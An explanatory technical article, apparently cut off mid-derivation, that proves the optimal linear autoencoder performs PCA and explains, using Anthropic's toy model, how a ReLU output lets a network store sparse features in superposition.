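# Why a linear autoencoder learns PCA, and how a ReLU on the output changes what it learns

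## The compression task and the two networks compared

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input, a list of numbers, as closely as it can. The encoder, the first half of the network, maps n input numbers to m hidden units, where m is smaller than n. The decoder, the second half, rebuilds the original n numbers from those m alone. The narrow hidden layer, called the bottleneck, forces the network to compress its input. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2022), a chapter of course notes, points out that a network with as many hidden units as inputs can pass everything straight through without compressing it.

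Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to lower a loss that measures how bad the copy is. The usual loss is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each output and the input it should match. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. An error of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the loss, four times as much as an error of 0.2.

How much information the bottleneck loses depends on which operations the network can perform. A linear network only multiplies and adds. The best linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method from 1901. It keeps m directions in the data and loses the rest. If a ReLU is added to the output, turning negative values into zeros, and the inputs are mostly zeros, the same network with the same m hidden units can store more than m separate properties of its input in overlapping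 directions. Researchers call this superposition.

The difference matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internals. Someone studying a layer with 1,000 hidden units needs an idea of how many properties to look for. If layers behaved like PCA, there would be at most 1,000, each with its own direction at right angles to all the others. With superposition there can be more than 1,000, and a search that assumes right angles will miss some properties and blend others together. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, note that researchers have already extracted millions of candidate directions from the hidden layers of large language models. That count is only suggestive, because whoever runs the extraction also decides how many directions to look for.

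### Principal component analysis in words

PCA uses variance and covariance. The variance of a measurement is the average squared difference from its mean, so it measures how spread out the values are. The covariance of two measurements is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when a straight-line rule doesn't help predict one from the other.

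*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) illustrates PCA with a ball on a spring that bounces back and forth along one line. An experimenter who doesn't know this films the ball with three cameras at odd angles, and each camera records two coordinates for the ball in every frame. Ten minutes of film at 120 frames a second gives 72,000 frames, each described by six numbers. Because the ball moves along one line, the frames also fall along a single straight line when plotted as points in six dimensions, apart from a little noise, and PCA finds that line.

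PCA first finds the direction in which the data points vary most. It then repeatedly adds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those already found, until there are m directions. Together they span the principal subspace, and PCA replaces each data point with the nearest point in that subspace. For the spring, m = 1 is enough because the other five dimensions hold only noise. Ren and MacKay show in *CSC 411 Lecture 12*, from the University of Toronto, that keeping as much variance as possible is equivalent to minimizing the squared error of the copy. This equivalence connects PCA to autoencoders.

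Real data are rarely as simple as the spring example, but they are often redundant. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) analyses nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the total variation and the second for 16.7%, so two numbers per tooth capture 95.5% of the variation in the nine measurements. The first component is a weighted average of all nine and roughly measures the tooth's overall size. Compression loses little here because teeth that are large in one measurement tend to be large in the others, which makes the covariances large.

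If the n measurements are independent, there is no redundancy to exploit, and compressing them into m directions loses some information. The experiment that established superposition as a research topic starts from this harder case.

### The toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, investigates whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The paper uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that may be present or absent, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a word that refers to a particular famous person. It acknowledges that the term is hard to define in a fully satisfactory way, but the toy model avoids this difficulty by defining each coordinate x_i of the input as one feature.

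The data are synthetic. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation probability p = 1 − S, the chance that a feature is non-zero in a given input, is often more convenient to use. When p is 1, the data are dense, with every feature active in every input. With 20 features and p = 0.1, an average input has two active features, and at p = 0.01 about four inputs in five are all zeros. Small p matters because many features of ordinary data are rarely present. Most patches of an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

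The features also differ in importance. The loss multiplies the squared error on feature i by a weight I_i, so that for each input it comes to

I_1 (x_1 − x'_1)² + I_2 (x_2 − x'_2)² + … + I_n (x_n − x'_n)²,

where x' is the network's copy of x. This stands in for the fact that some properties are more useful than others for whatever a real network has to do. A classifier that sorts dogs by breed gains a good deal from noticing floppy ears and much less from most other details.

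The encoder is a single matrix W with m rows and n columns, and it computes the hidden vector h = Wx. Column i of W, written W_i, is the representation vector of feature i. The hidden vector is the sum of the representation vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If only features 3 and 7 are active, then h = x_3 W_3 + x_7 W_7. A feature is a direction in hidden space in the sense that increasing its value moves h further along W_i. This idea predates the toy model. In word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

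Elhage and colleagues use tied weights, meaning that the decoder is W^T, the transpose of the encoder matrix. This makes clear which direction belongs to a feature, because the network both writes feature i into h and reads it out along W_i. They also add a bias b, with one constant per output. If the network does not store a feature, it can reduce its error by using the bias to output the feature's average value, p/2.

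From here the two networks differ in one step:

- linear network: x' = W^T W x + b
- ReLU-output network: x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(z, 0). It leaves 0.3 unchanged and turns −0.3 into 0. Practical networks contain many such functions, and Elhage and colleagues include one, reasoning that a real network would apply one when it used its features.

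Writing out a single output shows what to look for in a trained network. Before any ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖W_i‖² x_i + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (W_i · W_j) x_j) + b_i.

The first term is the feature itself, multiplied by the square of the length, or norm, of its representation vector W_i. The norm is near 1 for a feature the network represents, which comes back at close to full strength, and near 0 for a feature it has dropped. The middle term is interference, the effect of other active features on this output. It is zero when W_i is at right angles to every other representation vector. If W_i · W_j is 0.3 and feature j is fully active, the output for feature i rises by 0.3 whether or not feature i is present.

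Elhage and colleagues measure how much a feature i shares its direction with other features by projecting all the other representation vectors onto the direction of W_i and summing the squares. A total of 0 means that the feature has a dimension to itself. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate its direction as strongly as the feature itself can. Each feature in an antipodal pair, two features whose vectors point in opposite directions, has a total of exactly 1 when both vectors have length 1 and no other features overlap them.

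### Twenty features in five dimensions

The main demonstration uses n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden units and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature is 70% as important as the one before it. An error on the first feature is weighted nearly 900 times as heavily as the same error on the last. The first five features carry about 83% of the total importance. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network and several ReLU-output networks, each of the ReLU networks on data with a different level of sparsity.

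The linear network keeps the five most important features and drops the other fifteen. Its product W^T W is a 20-by-20 matrix with ones on the diagonal for the five features it keeps and zeros everywhere else. The bias is zero for those five and equals the average value for each of the rest. Elhage and colleagues look at W^T W rather than W because rotating the hidden space changes W but not the outputs, so the individual entries of W mean little. With good enough training, the linear network keeps the same five features however sparse its inputs are.

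Elhage and colleagues rightly describe this as analogous to learning the top principal components. The twenty features are independent and equally variable, so plain PCA would favor no direction over another. Here the importance weights determine the choice, as if the more important features varied more.

On dense data, the ReLU-output network does the same thing as the linear one, storing five features at right angles and discarding the other fifteen. As the data become sparser, it diverges from the linear network, and the number of features with norms near 1 rises above five. The less important features share dimensions first, while the most important ones each keep their own dimension until the data are sparser still. Features first share dimensions in antipodal pairs, which suit this network because the ReLU sets negative interference to zero. At high sparsity, every feature overlaps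 with others, and more complicated arrangements replace the pairs. Some of the interference is then positive, and negative biases appear with it.

A smaller version, with five features in two hidden dimensions, fits on a flat page:

| Data | What the ReLU-output network stores |
|---|---|
| Dense | The two most important features, at right angles; the other three dropped |
| 80% sparse | The four most important features, as two antipodal pairs; the fifth dropped |
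| 90% sparse | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

In all of these cases, both networks have the same number of weights, the hidden layer stays the same width, and the ReLU adds no trainable parameters. The extra features therefore cannot come from extra capacity in the ordinary sense. Sparsity alone doesn't explain them either, since the linear network learns no extra features from sparse data. Learning them requires both sparse data and the ReLU.

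Elhage and colleagues also got essentially the same result in a larger version with 80 features, 20 hidden units and a gentler decline in importance (0.9^i). *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive re-implementation, lets readers train either network with 20 features and 5 hidden units at activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.001. Guo and colleagues have since trained the ReLU-output network with 10,000 equally important features.

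Even with 10,000 features, this is a small model trained on synthetic data. The experimenters chose the input distribution and made the features independent, and the network has one matrix and is trained only to copy its input. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. On its own, the experiment can only establish that superposition happens in at least one trained network under fairly natural conditions. The setup is useful because the experimenters know the true features in advance, which nobody does for a language model, and can check the network's directions against them one by one.

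## Why the best linear autoencoder is PCA

The linear network that Elhage and colleagues trained kept five features and dropped fifteen. No other weights would have given it a smaller loss. The proof uses matrix algebra older than neural networks, and it holds for any data, not just their synthetic features.

### The bias takes care of the averages

Write M for the product W^T W, so that the linear network computes x' = Mx + b, and write μ for the vector of the features' average values. The error on an input is x − Mx − b. For any given M, the bias that minimizes the average squared error is the average of x − Mx, which gives

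b = (I − M) μ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

With this bias, the error becomes (I − M)(x − μ). A network without a bias would make the same error on centered data, which has already had the average subtracted. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence to leave the bias out of the rest of its analysis. The formula for the bias also explains the biases in the twenty-feature network, which are zero where the diagonal entry of M is 1 and equal to the feature's average where it is 0.

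If the averages are far from zero, a network without a bias may have to use one of its m dimensions to reproduce them. Baldi and Lu (2011) warn in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* that the centered and uncentered versions of the problem generally have different solutions.

### The best map of limited rank

From here on, x stands for a centered input, and the loss is the average of ‖(I − M)x‖². M sends every input through m hidden units, so its outputs span at most m dimensions, which means its rank is at most m. Without this limit, the best choice would be M = I, which has no error. The task is to find the matrix of rank at most m that reproduces the data best.

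Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, solved this problem for psychologists. If N people each take n tests, their scores form an n-by-N table. The psychologists theorized that a few underlying abilities account for most of the scores, so a low-rank table should come close to the real one. Eckart and Young found which low-rank table comes closest in squared error. The result is usually named after them, although Erhard Schmidt had proved it for integral operators in 1907, according to a note on Netlib (1987), a repository of mathematical software.

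The theorem starts from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any table as a sum of layers. Each layer is one pattern across the tests multiplied by one pattern across the people, scaled by a non-negative number called a singular value. The patterns of different layers are at right angles. The best approximation of rank m keeps the m layers with the largest singular values and drops the rest. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. This approximation is unique unless the smallest singular value kept equals the largest one discarded.

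Eckart and Young proved this by considering small rotations of the approximating table. No small rotation of the best approximation can reduce the error, and they showed that the approximation must then share its patterns with the original table. Only the singular values remain to be chosen, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the original values and the chosen ones. Since only m of the chosen values can be non-zero, the error is smallest when they match the m largest original values.

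For an autoencoder, the columns of the table are the centered inputs. The patterns across the rows are the principal directions u_1, …, u_n. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. The matrix stretches u_i by the eigenvalue λ_i, which is the variance of the data along u_i and equals the corresponding squared singular value divided by the number of inputs. We number the directions so that λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue and λ_n the smallest.

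In this setting there is also a short direct proof:

1. The outputs of M lie in some m-dimensional subspace. The point of that subspace nearest to x is the orthogonal projection of x, written Px. Replacing M with P therefore cannot increase the error.
2. By Pythagoras, ‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖². The left side doesn't depend on the network, so the smallest error goes with the largest retained variance, the average of ‖Px‖².
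3. The retained variance is c_1 λ_1 + … + c_n λ_n, where c_i = ‖P u_i‖² measures how much of principal direction i lies inside the subspace. Each c_i is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to m.
4. The sum is therefore largest when c_i is 1 for the m largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest.

The best subspace is the principal subspace, and the loss that remains is

λ_(m+1) + λ_(m+2) + … + λ_n,

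the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues.

Tying the weights does not raise the minimum loss. If the rows of W are the first m principal directions, W^T W is exactly the projection onto the principal subspace, and a network with a separate encoder and decoder cannot achieve a lower loss than this projection.

The toy model weights each feature's squared error by its importance. Multiplying each centered feature by the square root of its importance turns this weighted loss into ordinary squared error on the rescaled data. The toy features are independent, so the principal directions of the rescaled data are the features themselves, and each eigenvalue is a feature's importance multiplied by its variance. With equal variances, the eigenvalues are ordered by importance alone, and keeping the first five features leaves about 17% of the loss the network would have if it output only averages.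 If features are correlated and differ in importance, the best map in the original coordinates is generally not symmetric. A tied network then falls somewhat short of the optimum, because its map W^T W is always symmetric.

### Two correlated features and one hidden unit

If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, their covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), so the direction in which the features rise together has eigenvalue 1.8. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), so the direction in which one rises as the other falls has eigenvalue 0.2. The two eigenvalues add to 2, the total variance.

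With one hidden unit, PCA keeps only the first direction. Scaled to length 1, this direction is (0.707, 0.707), which is also the single row of W. Every entry of W^T W is then 0.5, so both outputs equal the average of the two inputs. The autoencoder reconstructs (1.0, 0.6) as (0.8, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2, but such inputs are rare when the correlation is 0.8. The average squared error is 0.2, which is the eigenvalue of the discarded direction.

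| What the hidden unit holds | What the decoder does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the two features | Outputs it for both | 0.2 |
| Feature 1 | Outputs it for feature 1 and 0.8 times it for feature 2 | 0.36 |
| Feature 1 | Outputs it for feature 1 and the mean for feature 2 | 1 |
| The difference between the features | Outputs half of it for feature 1 and minus half for feature 2 | 1.8 |
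| Nothing | Outputs both means | 2 |

The two rows for feature 1 use the same encoder. Projecting onto feature 1 discards all the variance of feature 2, so the error is 1. A decoder with its own weights can use feature 1 to predict feature 2, which reduces the error to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This is still worse than PCA because the encoder uses only one feature.

In the PCA solution, both features have the same representation vector, a single number equal to 0.707. Raising feature 1 by 0.5 therefore has the same effect on the outputs as raising feature 2 by 0.5. The network stores one mixture of the two features and loses the difference between them, so it has not usefully stored two features in one dimension.

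### No encoder can make up for an affine decoder

If the decoder is affine, meaning that it multiplies the m hidden units by a matrix and adds a constant, no encoder, not even a deep network, can achieve a lower loss than PCA.

Let the encoder be any function f from n numbers to m numbers, and let the decoder compute x' = D f(x) + c, where D is an n-by-m matrix and c is a constant vector. Each reconstruction x' is c plus a linear combination of the m columns of D, so all the reconstructions lie in one flat of at most m dimensions (a line if m = 1, a plane if m = 2, and so on). The flat need not pass through the origin. The encoder determines only where in the flat each reconstruction lies.

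Now let Q be the projection onto the directions at right angles to the flat. There are at least n − m of them. Every reconstruction has the same component in those directions, namely Qc. Working with the original, uncentered x, the squared error on any input is therefore at least ‖Q(x − c)‖², whatever the encoder does. The average of this quantity over the data is

(average of ‖Q(x − μ)‖²) + ‖Q(μ − c)‖².

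The second term is never negative, and it is zero when the flat passes through the mean. The first term is the variance of the data in the directions perpendicular to the flat. By the counting argument used for PCA, this variance is at least the sum of the n − m smallest eigenvalues, so the loss of any such network is at least the PCA loss.

Eckart and Young's theorem leads to the same bound. The centered table of reconstructions has rank at most m, and the theorem applies to every table of rank at most m, no matter how its columns were computed.

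The bound holds even when the hidden units contain all the information in the input. Suppose two features lie between 0 and 1, and an encoder interleaves their decimal digits, so that 0.314 and 0.271 become 0.321741. A suitable nonlinear decoder could separate the digits and recover both features, but an affine decoder could only map the number to a point on a line. Its average error would be at least the smaller of the two eigenvalues.

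The bound also applies to importance-weighted loss, since an affine decoder remains affine after each output is rescaled. It doesn't apply to a decoder that ends in a ReLU, because setting negative outputs to zero can move a reconstruction off the flat. The ReLU-output network has a linear encoder, so any advantage over PCA must come from the ReLU after its decoder.

### One minimum and many saddle points

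Knowing the best weights doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Training moves in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting that is better than all its neighbors but not the best overall. In the late 1980s, researchers noticed in simulations that local minima seldom caused serious trouble, but they had no proof for any network of this kind. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, gave a proof for linear networks by describing the loss across all possible settings of the weights.

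They studied a network with untied weights, so its encoder and decoder were separate matrices. The result is less obvious than it may look, because the bottleneck makes the problem non-convex (not bowl-shaped) even though the network is linear and the error is squared. For example, one matrix of rank 1 can copy only feature 1 and another can copy only feature 2, but their average copies both features at half strength and has rank 2, so a network with one hidden unit cannot compute it. Baldi and Lu list the belief that the problem must be convex among common misconceptions.

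The problem becomes convex if either the encoder or the decoder is fixed, because finding the other is then linear regression. Baldi and Hornik wrote down the condition for the best encoder given the decoder and the condition for the best decoder given the encoder. Weights that satisfy both conditions are a critical point, where the loss is flat to first order. If all m hidden dimensions are in use, the network at a critical point projects its input onto the span of m principal directions. These can be any m of the n directions, not necessarily the ones with the largest eigenvalues. The loss is the sum of the eigenvalues of the remaining directions.

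Only choosing the m largest eigenvalues gives a minimum, and this minimum is global. All the other critical points are saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. These include points where the network uses fewer than m dimensions, such as when all weights are zero.

The proof that the other points are saddles finds a way down from each of them. Suppose the network keeps direction u_j but leaves out a direction u_k with a larger eigenvalue. Tilt the kept direction slightly, replacing u_j with u_j + ε u_k scaled back to length 1. The loss falls by

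(λ_k − λ_j) ε² / (1 + ε²),

which is positive however small ε is. In the two-feature example, a network that keeps only the difference between the features has a loss of 1.8. Tilting its direction with ε = 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.016. The gain is small because it grows with the square of ε, which is also why the loss looks flat at the saddle itself.

An untied version of the twenty-feature network has one kind of minimum and 15,503 kinds of saddle that use all five dimensions, because there are 15,504 ways to choose five directions out of twenty. Kunin and colleagues found that each saddle has one independent way down for every pair made up of a direction the network kept and a direction with a larger eigenvalue that it left out. A network that keeps the five least important features has 75 ways down. One that keeps features 1 to 4 and feature 6 has only one, which is to turn feature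 6 toward feature 5. Baldi had already noted in *Linear Learning* that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because they have fewer ways down.

Baldi and Hornik assumed that the covariance matrix is invertible and has no two equal eigenvalues, which they considered a mild restriction because a little noise in the data is enough to satisfy it. Baldi and Lu point out that local minima can appear if some of the network's connections are missing or have fixed weights. Adding linear layers does not change the optimum or create bad local minima. For example, a network with layers of 10, 5, 3, 5 and 10 units has the same best solution as one with layers of 10, 3 and 10, which is PCA with three directions. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved a 1989 conjecture that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth and width, although deeper networks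 can have saddles with no downward curvature. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025) reports that linear autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs also have a global minimum built from the top components and saddles at all other critical points.

For tied weights, *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that an idealized form of gradient descent converges to a critical point if the rows of W start at right angles to each other with length 1. In *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026) find that in some limits of large tied networks, training can get stuck away from the PCA optimum if the starting weights are unlucky.

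### The network learns a subspace, not directions

The best linear autoencoder makes the same reconstructions as PCA, but its hidden units don't necessarily hold the principal component scores. PCA gives an ordered list of directions, while the autoencoder's loss depends only on the subspace those directions span.

In an untied network with encoder E and decoder D, the outputs depend only on the product DE. Replacing E with GE and D with DG⁻¹, where G is any invertible m-by-m matrix, leaves every output unchanged because G⁻¹ and G cancel. For example, if one optimal network has the first principal component a in its first hidden unit and the second component b in its second, another network with the same loss has a + b in the first and b in the second. Its decoder subtracts the second unit's value from the first's to recover the component along a.

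Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to arrive at a fairly "random" looking G. They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA. In those simulations, the variance seemed to be spread evenly across the hidden units, whereas PCA would have concentrated most of it in the first few.

Tied weights remove most of this freedom. Replacing W with RW changes W^T W to W^T R^T R W, which is the same matrix for every W only if R^T R = I, meaning R is a rotation or reflection. A tied network can therefore put 0.8a + 0.6b in one hidden unit and −0.6a + 0.8b in the other, but not a + b and b. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the norms of the representation vectors and the interference between features are well defined. At the optimum, the squared norms of all n representation vectors sum to m, because W^T W is a projection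 onto m dimensions. In the two-feature example, each vector has a squared norm of 0.5.

Anyone who has the right subspace can still recover the principal directions by applying an SVD to the hidden vectors, as Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) note in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*. The weights of a tied network are not enough by themselves, because all m singular values of W equal 1 at the optimum, so an SVD of W cannot distinguish one set of directions in the subspace from another.

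Kunin and colleagues began with a result that seemed to contradict this. A 2018 paper by Plaut presented a theorem, supported by experiments, that the principal directions could be read off the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder. When Kunin and colleagues looked at the code, they found that the training had used L2 regularization, a common practice that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Plaut retracted the theorem after they wrote to him, but his experimental observation was correct, and they proved that the penalty caused it.

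In the simplest case, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, the network copies its input perfectly whenever the encoder and decoder weights multiply to 1. Without a penalty, the pairs (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) are equally good. The penalty on the sum of squared weights favors (1, 1), whose sum is 2 rather than 100.01. In larger networks, the same effect rules out every change of hidden basis except rotations and reflections. Kunin and colleagues proved that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder at every critical point of the penalized loss, so a network that starts with untied weights ends up with tied ones.

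The penalty also shrinks the reconstructions, and it shrinks some directions more than others. Let α be the strength of the penalty, measured on the same scale as the eigenvalues. Along a principal direction that the network keeps, the output is

1 − α/λ_i

times the input. If λ_i is smaller than α, the network drops the direction altogether. For the two correlated features with two hidden units and α = 0.1, the network returns about 94% of the variation along the direction with eigenvalue 1.8, but only 50% along the direction with eigenvalue 0.2. If α rises to 0.3, it drops the second direction even though it has a hidden unit to spare.

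This unequal shrinkage makes the principal directions recoverable. The decoder now has a different singular value for each direction, so its SVD can separate them. The directions are the decoder's left singular vectors, which are patterns across the n outputs. The shrinkage also makes the reconstructions less accurate than those of plain PCA.

To check the theory, Kunin and colleagues trained linear autoencoders with no penalty, with a penalty on the product of the two weight matrices, and with the usual penalty on each matrix separately. They first used 20-dimensional synthetic data and networks with 10 hidden units. Only the penalty on each matrix brought the encoder close to the transposed decoder, and the amount of shrinkage matched the formula. They then trained networks with nine hidden units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Again, only the penalty on each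 matrix produced a decoder whose left singular vectors matched the principal directions, apart from their signs.

Even then, a single hidden unit may not correspond to a single principal direction, because the usual penalty still permits rotations. Bao and colleagues ruled out these rotations by penalizing each hidden unit by a different amount. At the optimum, the least penalized unit represents the direction with the greatest variance, the second least penalized unit represents the direction with the next greatest, and so on, although gradient descent is slow to reach this optimum.

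None of these penalties can recover directions that the data do not determine. If n independent features all have the same variance v and the same importance, every eigenvalue equals v, so any m-dimensional subspace leaves a loss of (n − m)v. A linear network that keeps m of the features intact therefore does no better than one that keeps m arbitrary mixtures of all n.

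## Why the linear network cannot make use of sparsity

In the twenty-feature experiment, the linear network kept the same five features however sparse its inputs were. This follows from the PCA result, because PCA uses only the covariance matrix of the data. Two datasets can share a covariance matrix even if features are rare in one and always present in the other.

### Only means and covariances enter the loss

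Once the bias has its best value, the error on output i is a weighted sum of the centered features,

a_1 (x_1 − μ_1) + a_2 (x_2 − μ_2) + … + a_n (x_n − μ_n),

where the weights a_1, …, a_n are row i of I − M. Squaring this sum gives products of two centered features. The average of such a product is the covariance of the two features, or the variance if both factors are the same feature. The average squared error therefore depends on M and the covariances, and on nothing else in the data. Importance weights only multiply each output's error by a constant.

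Two datasets with the same covariance matrix give the same loss for every W, so the loss has the same minimum and saddle points for both. Their means may differ, because the bias compensates for the difference. Sparsity also affects other statistics, such as the average fourth power of a feature or the fraction of inputs where the feature is zero, but the squared error of a linear network does not depend on them.

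The same is true if a linear network predicts something other than its own input. *On Reduced Rank Regression* (2026) gives a formula for the best linear map of limited rank from any inputs to any targets. The formula depends only on the average products of the inputs with each other and with the targets.

### The variance of a sparse feature

A toy feature has an average of p/2 and an average square of p/3, so its variance is

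σ² = p/3 − p²/4.

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) uses the same formula to analyze the toy model. The table gives the formula's results for the twenty-feature experiment, with importances 0.7^i and five hidden units.

| p | Variance of each feature | Loss if the network outputs only averages | Loss if it keeps the five most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.194 | 0.0325 |
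| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.072 | 0.0120 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0077 | 0.0013 |

The loss falls by a factor of 25 from the first row to the last, but a network that stores nothing improves by the same factor, so the drop doesn't show that the network has made use of sparsity. The variance shrinks equally for all twenty features, so their ranking doesn't change, and the best network's loss is about 17% of the loss from storing nothing in every row. The slopes of the loss also shrink, so on centered data, plain gradient descent with a fixed step size needs about 25 times as many steps at p = 0.01 as at p = 1. If training stops early, it may look as if sparsity had changed the network's solution.

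As features become sparser, the variance rises from 1/12 at p = 1 to a peak of 1/9 at p = 2/3, then falls back to 1/12 at p = 1/3. A dataset in which every feature is always active therefore has the same covariance matrix as one in which each feature is missing from two thirds of the inputs. The linear network has the same best weights and the same minimum loss on both.

If features differ in p, sparsity affects which ones the network keeps, but only through their variance. With equal importances, a feature with p = 0.1 ranks above one with p = 0.01, and the rarer feature would need to be more than nine times as important to rank higher. Also with equal importances, a feature that is present two-thirds of the time ranks above one that is always present, because its variance is higher.

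A feature that is rarely nonzero can have the same variance as a common one if its nonzero values are larger. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) studies features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1/p. Each feature's overall variance is therefore 1 for every p, so a linear network has exactly the same loss on very sparse data as on dense data.

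Their own network has a nonlinear encoder, which reduces each hidden unit to its sign (+1 or −1), and a linear decoder. They prove that when such networks are large, gradient descent follows essentially the same path on the sparse data as on dense Gaussian data and ends with the same error. With m hidden units and n features, that error is 1 − (2/π)(m/n) of each feature's variance, or 84% when m is a quarter of n. PCA's error would be 75%, which agrees with the earlier result that no encoder can beat PCA if the decoder is affine.

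The theorem covers only Gaussian values. For other distributions, Kögler and colleagues found in experiments that training ends in one of two kinds of solution. One is a random rotation, which has the same error as on Gaussian data. The other passes on the signs of m individual features, and it has a lower error than the rotation only if the average magnitude of a feature with variance 1 exceeds about 0.80. A feature that is non-zero in less than about 64% of inputs can't reach that average, whatever its distribution, so the network learns a rotation on sparse data.

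### Feature benefit and interference

If the features are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², the loss has a simple form. Row i of I − M has the entry 1 − ‖W_i‖² in position i and −W_i · W_j in every other position j. The covariances between different features are zero, so only the squares of these entries remain. Multiplying by the importances and adding up the outputs gives

loss = σ² × [ Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ over i ≠ j of I_i (W_i · W_j)² ].

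Elhage and colleagues derived the expression in brackets by adapting a result by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn. They assumed Gaussian inputs, but the derivation works for any inputs with equal variances and zero correlations.

Toy Models of Superposition calls the first term feature benefit. It represents what the network can gain by storing a feature. The contribution of feature i to the loss falls from I_i to zero as the norm of W_i rises from 0 to 1. The second term is interference. Each overlapping pair counts twice, because each feature disturbs the output for the other. The dot product is squared, so an overlap of −0.3 adds as much to the loss as one of +0.3. Squaring also makes one large overlap worse than several small ones with the same total. If all importances are 1, a single overlap of 0.3 adds 0.18 to the interference term, counting both outputs, while three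 overlaps of 0.1 add only 0.06.

Sparsity affects only σ², which multiplies both terms. A rarer feature disturbs the outputs for other features less often, but the network also benefits less often from having stored it. In a linear network, the interference and the benefit shrink in the same proportion, so making features rarer never makes overlap more worthwhile.

### Storing more than m features

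If all importances are 1, the expression in brackets is the sum of the squared entries of I − W^T W. It can also be written with the eigenvalues of W^T W. At most m of these are non-zero, so we can call them s_1, …, s_m and set the other n − m to zero. The expression becomes

(1 − s_1)² + … + (1 − s_m)² + (n − m).

It is never less than n − m, and it equals n − m only if all m eigenvalues equal 1, which makes W^T W a projection. Storing m features at right angles reaches this minimum, so no arrangement of overlapping vectors can do better.

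Suppose the network nevertheless stores k features at full strength, with k larger than m, and drops the rest. The squared norms of the k vectors add up to k, and so do the eigenvalues. The cost is lowest when the eigenvalues are all equal to k/m, and even then the expression exceeds its minimum by

(k − m)² / m.

With twenty features and five hidden units, a linear network's minimum loss is 15. Storing a sixth feature raises it to at least 15.2. Storing ten features as five antipodal pairs raises it to 20, the same as storing nothing. Storing all twenty at full strength raises it to at least 60, three times the loss from storing nothing.

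Separate encoder and decoder weights don't avoid this interference. Cowsik and colleagues prove that if a map of rank m, symmetric or not, returns every feature at full strength, the interference variance, averaged over the outputs, is at least σ²(n/m − 1). In the twenty-feature case, this bound is three times the variance of the features.

The hidden units may still contain enough information to recover the input. Compressed sensing methods can use sparsity to reconstruct an input exactly from fewer numbers than it has coordinates. Cowsik and colleagues note that these methods solve an optimization problem for each input, using the known compression matrix. A linear decoder instead applies the same weighted sums to every input, whichever features are active.

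### Importance weights

When features are uncorrelated but differ in importance or variance, the network keeps the m features with the largest importance times variance. Overlap then strictly increases the loss if this product is larger for the last feature kept than for the first one dropped. For example, take two features with variance 1, importances 1 and 0.7, and a single hidden unit. Keeping the first feature leaves a loss of 0.7, and keeping the second leaves 1. Mixing them equally, with W = (0.707, −0.707), leaves 0.85.

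This ranking requires each feature to have the same importance in every input, because only then does rescaling the features reduce the task to ordinary PCA. Gillis and Glineur (2010) prove in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* that if the weights can vary freely between entries of the data table, finding the best approximation is NP-hard even at rank one, so no efficient general method is known and there may be none. Their three-by-three example already has four local minima. Fitting the toy model would become this harder problem if, say, floppy ears mattered only in pictures of dogs.

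When features are correlated and differ in importance, a linear network with tied weights generally cannot match the best encoder and decoder. The best encoder multiplies each feature by the square root of its importance and projects the result onto the principal directions of the scaled data. The best decoder then has to divide by those square roots. An untied network can do this, but a tied network must use the same weights in the encoder and decoder. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) derives the best encoder and decoder for any set of targets, and with the scaled inputs as targets, its solution is PCA on the scaled data.

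Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, as in the earlier example, but the first has importance 4 and the second has importance 1. With one hidden unit, the best map is

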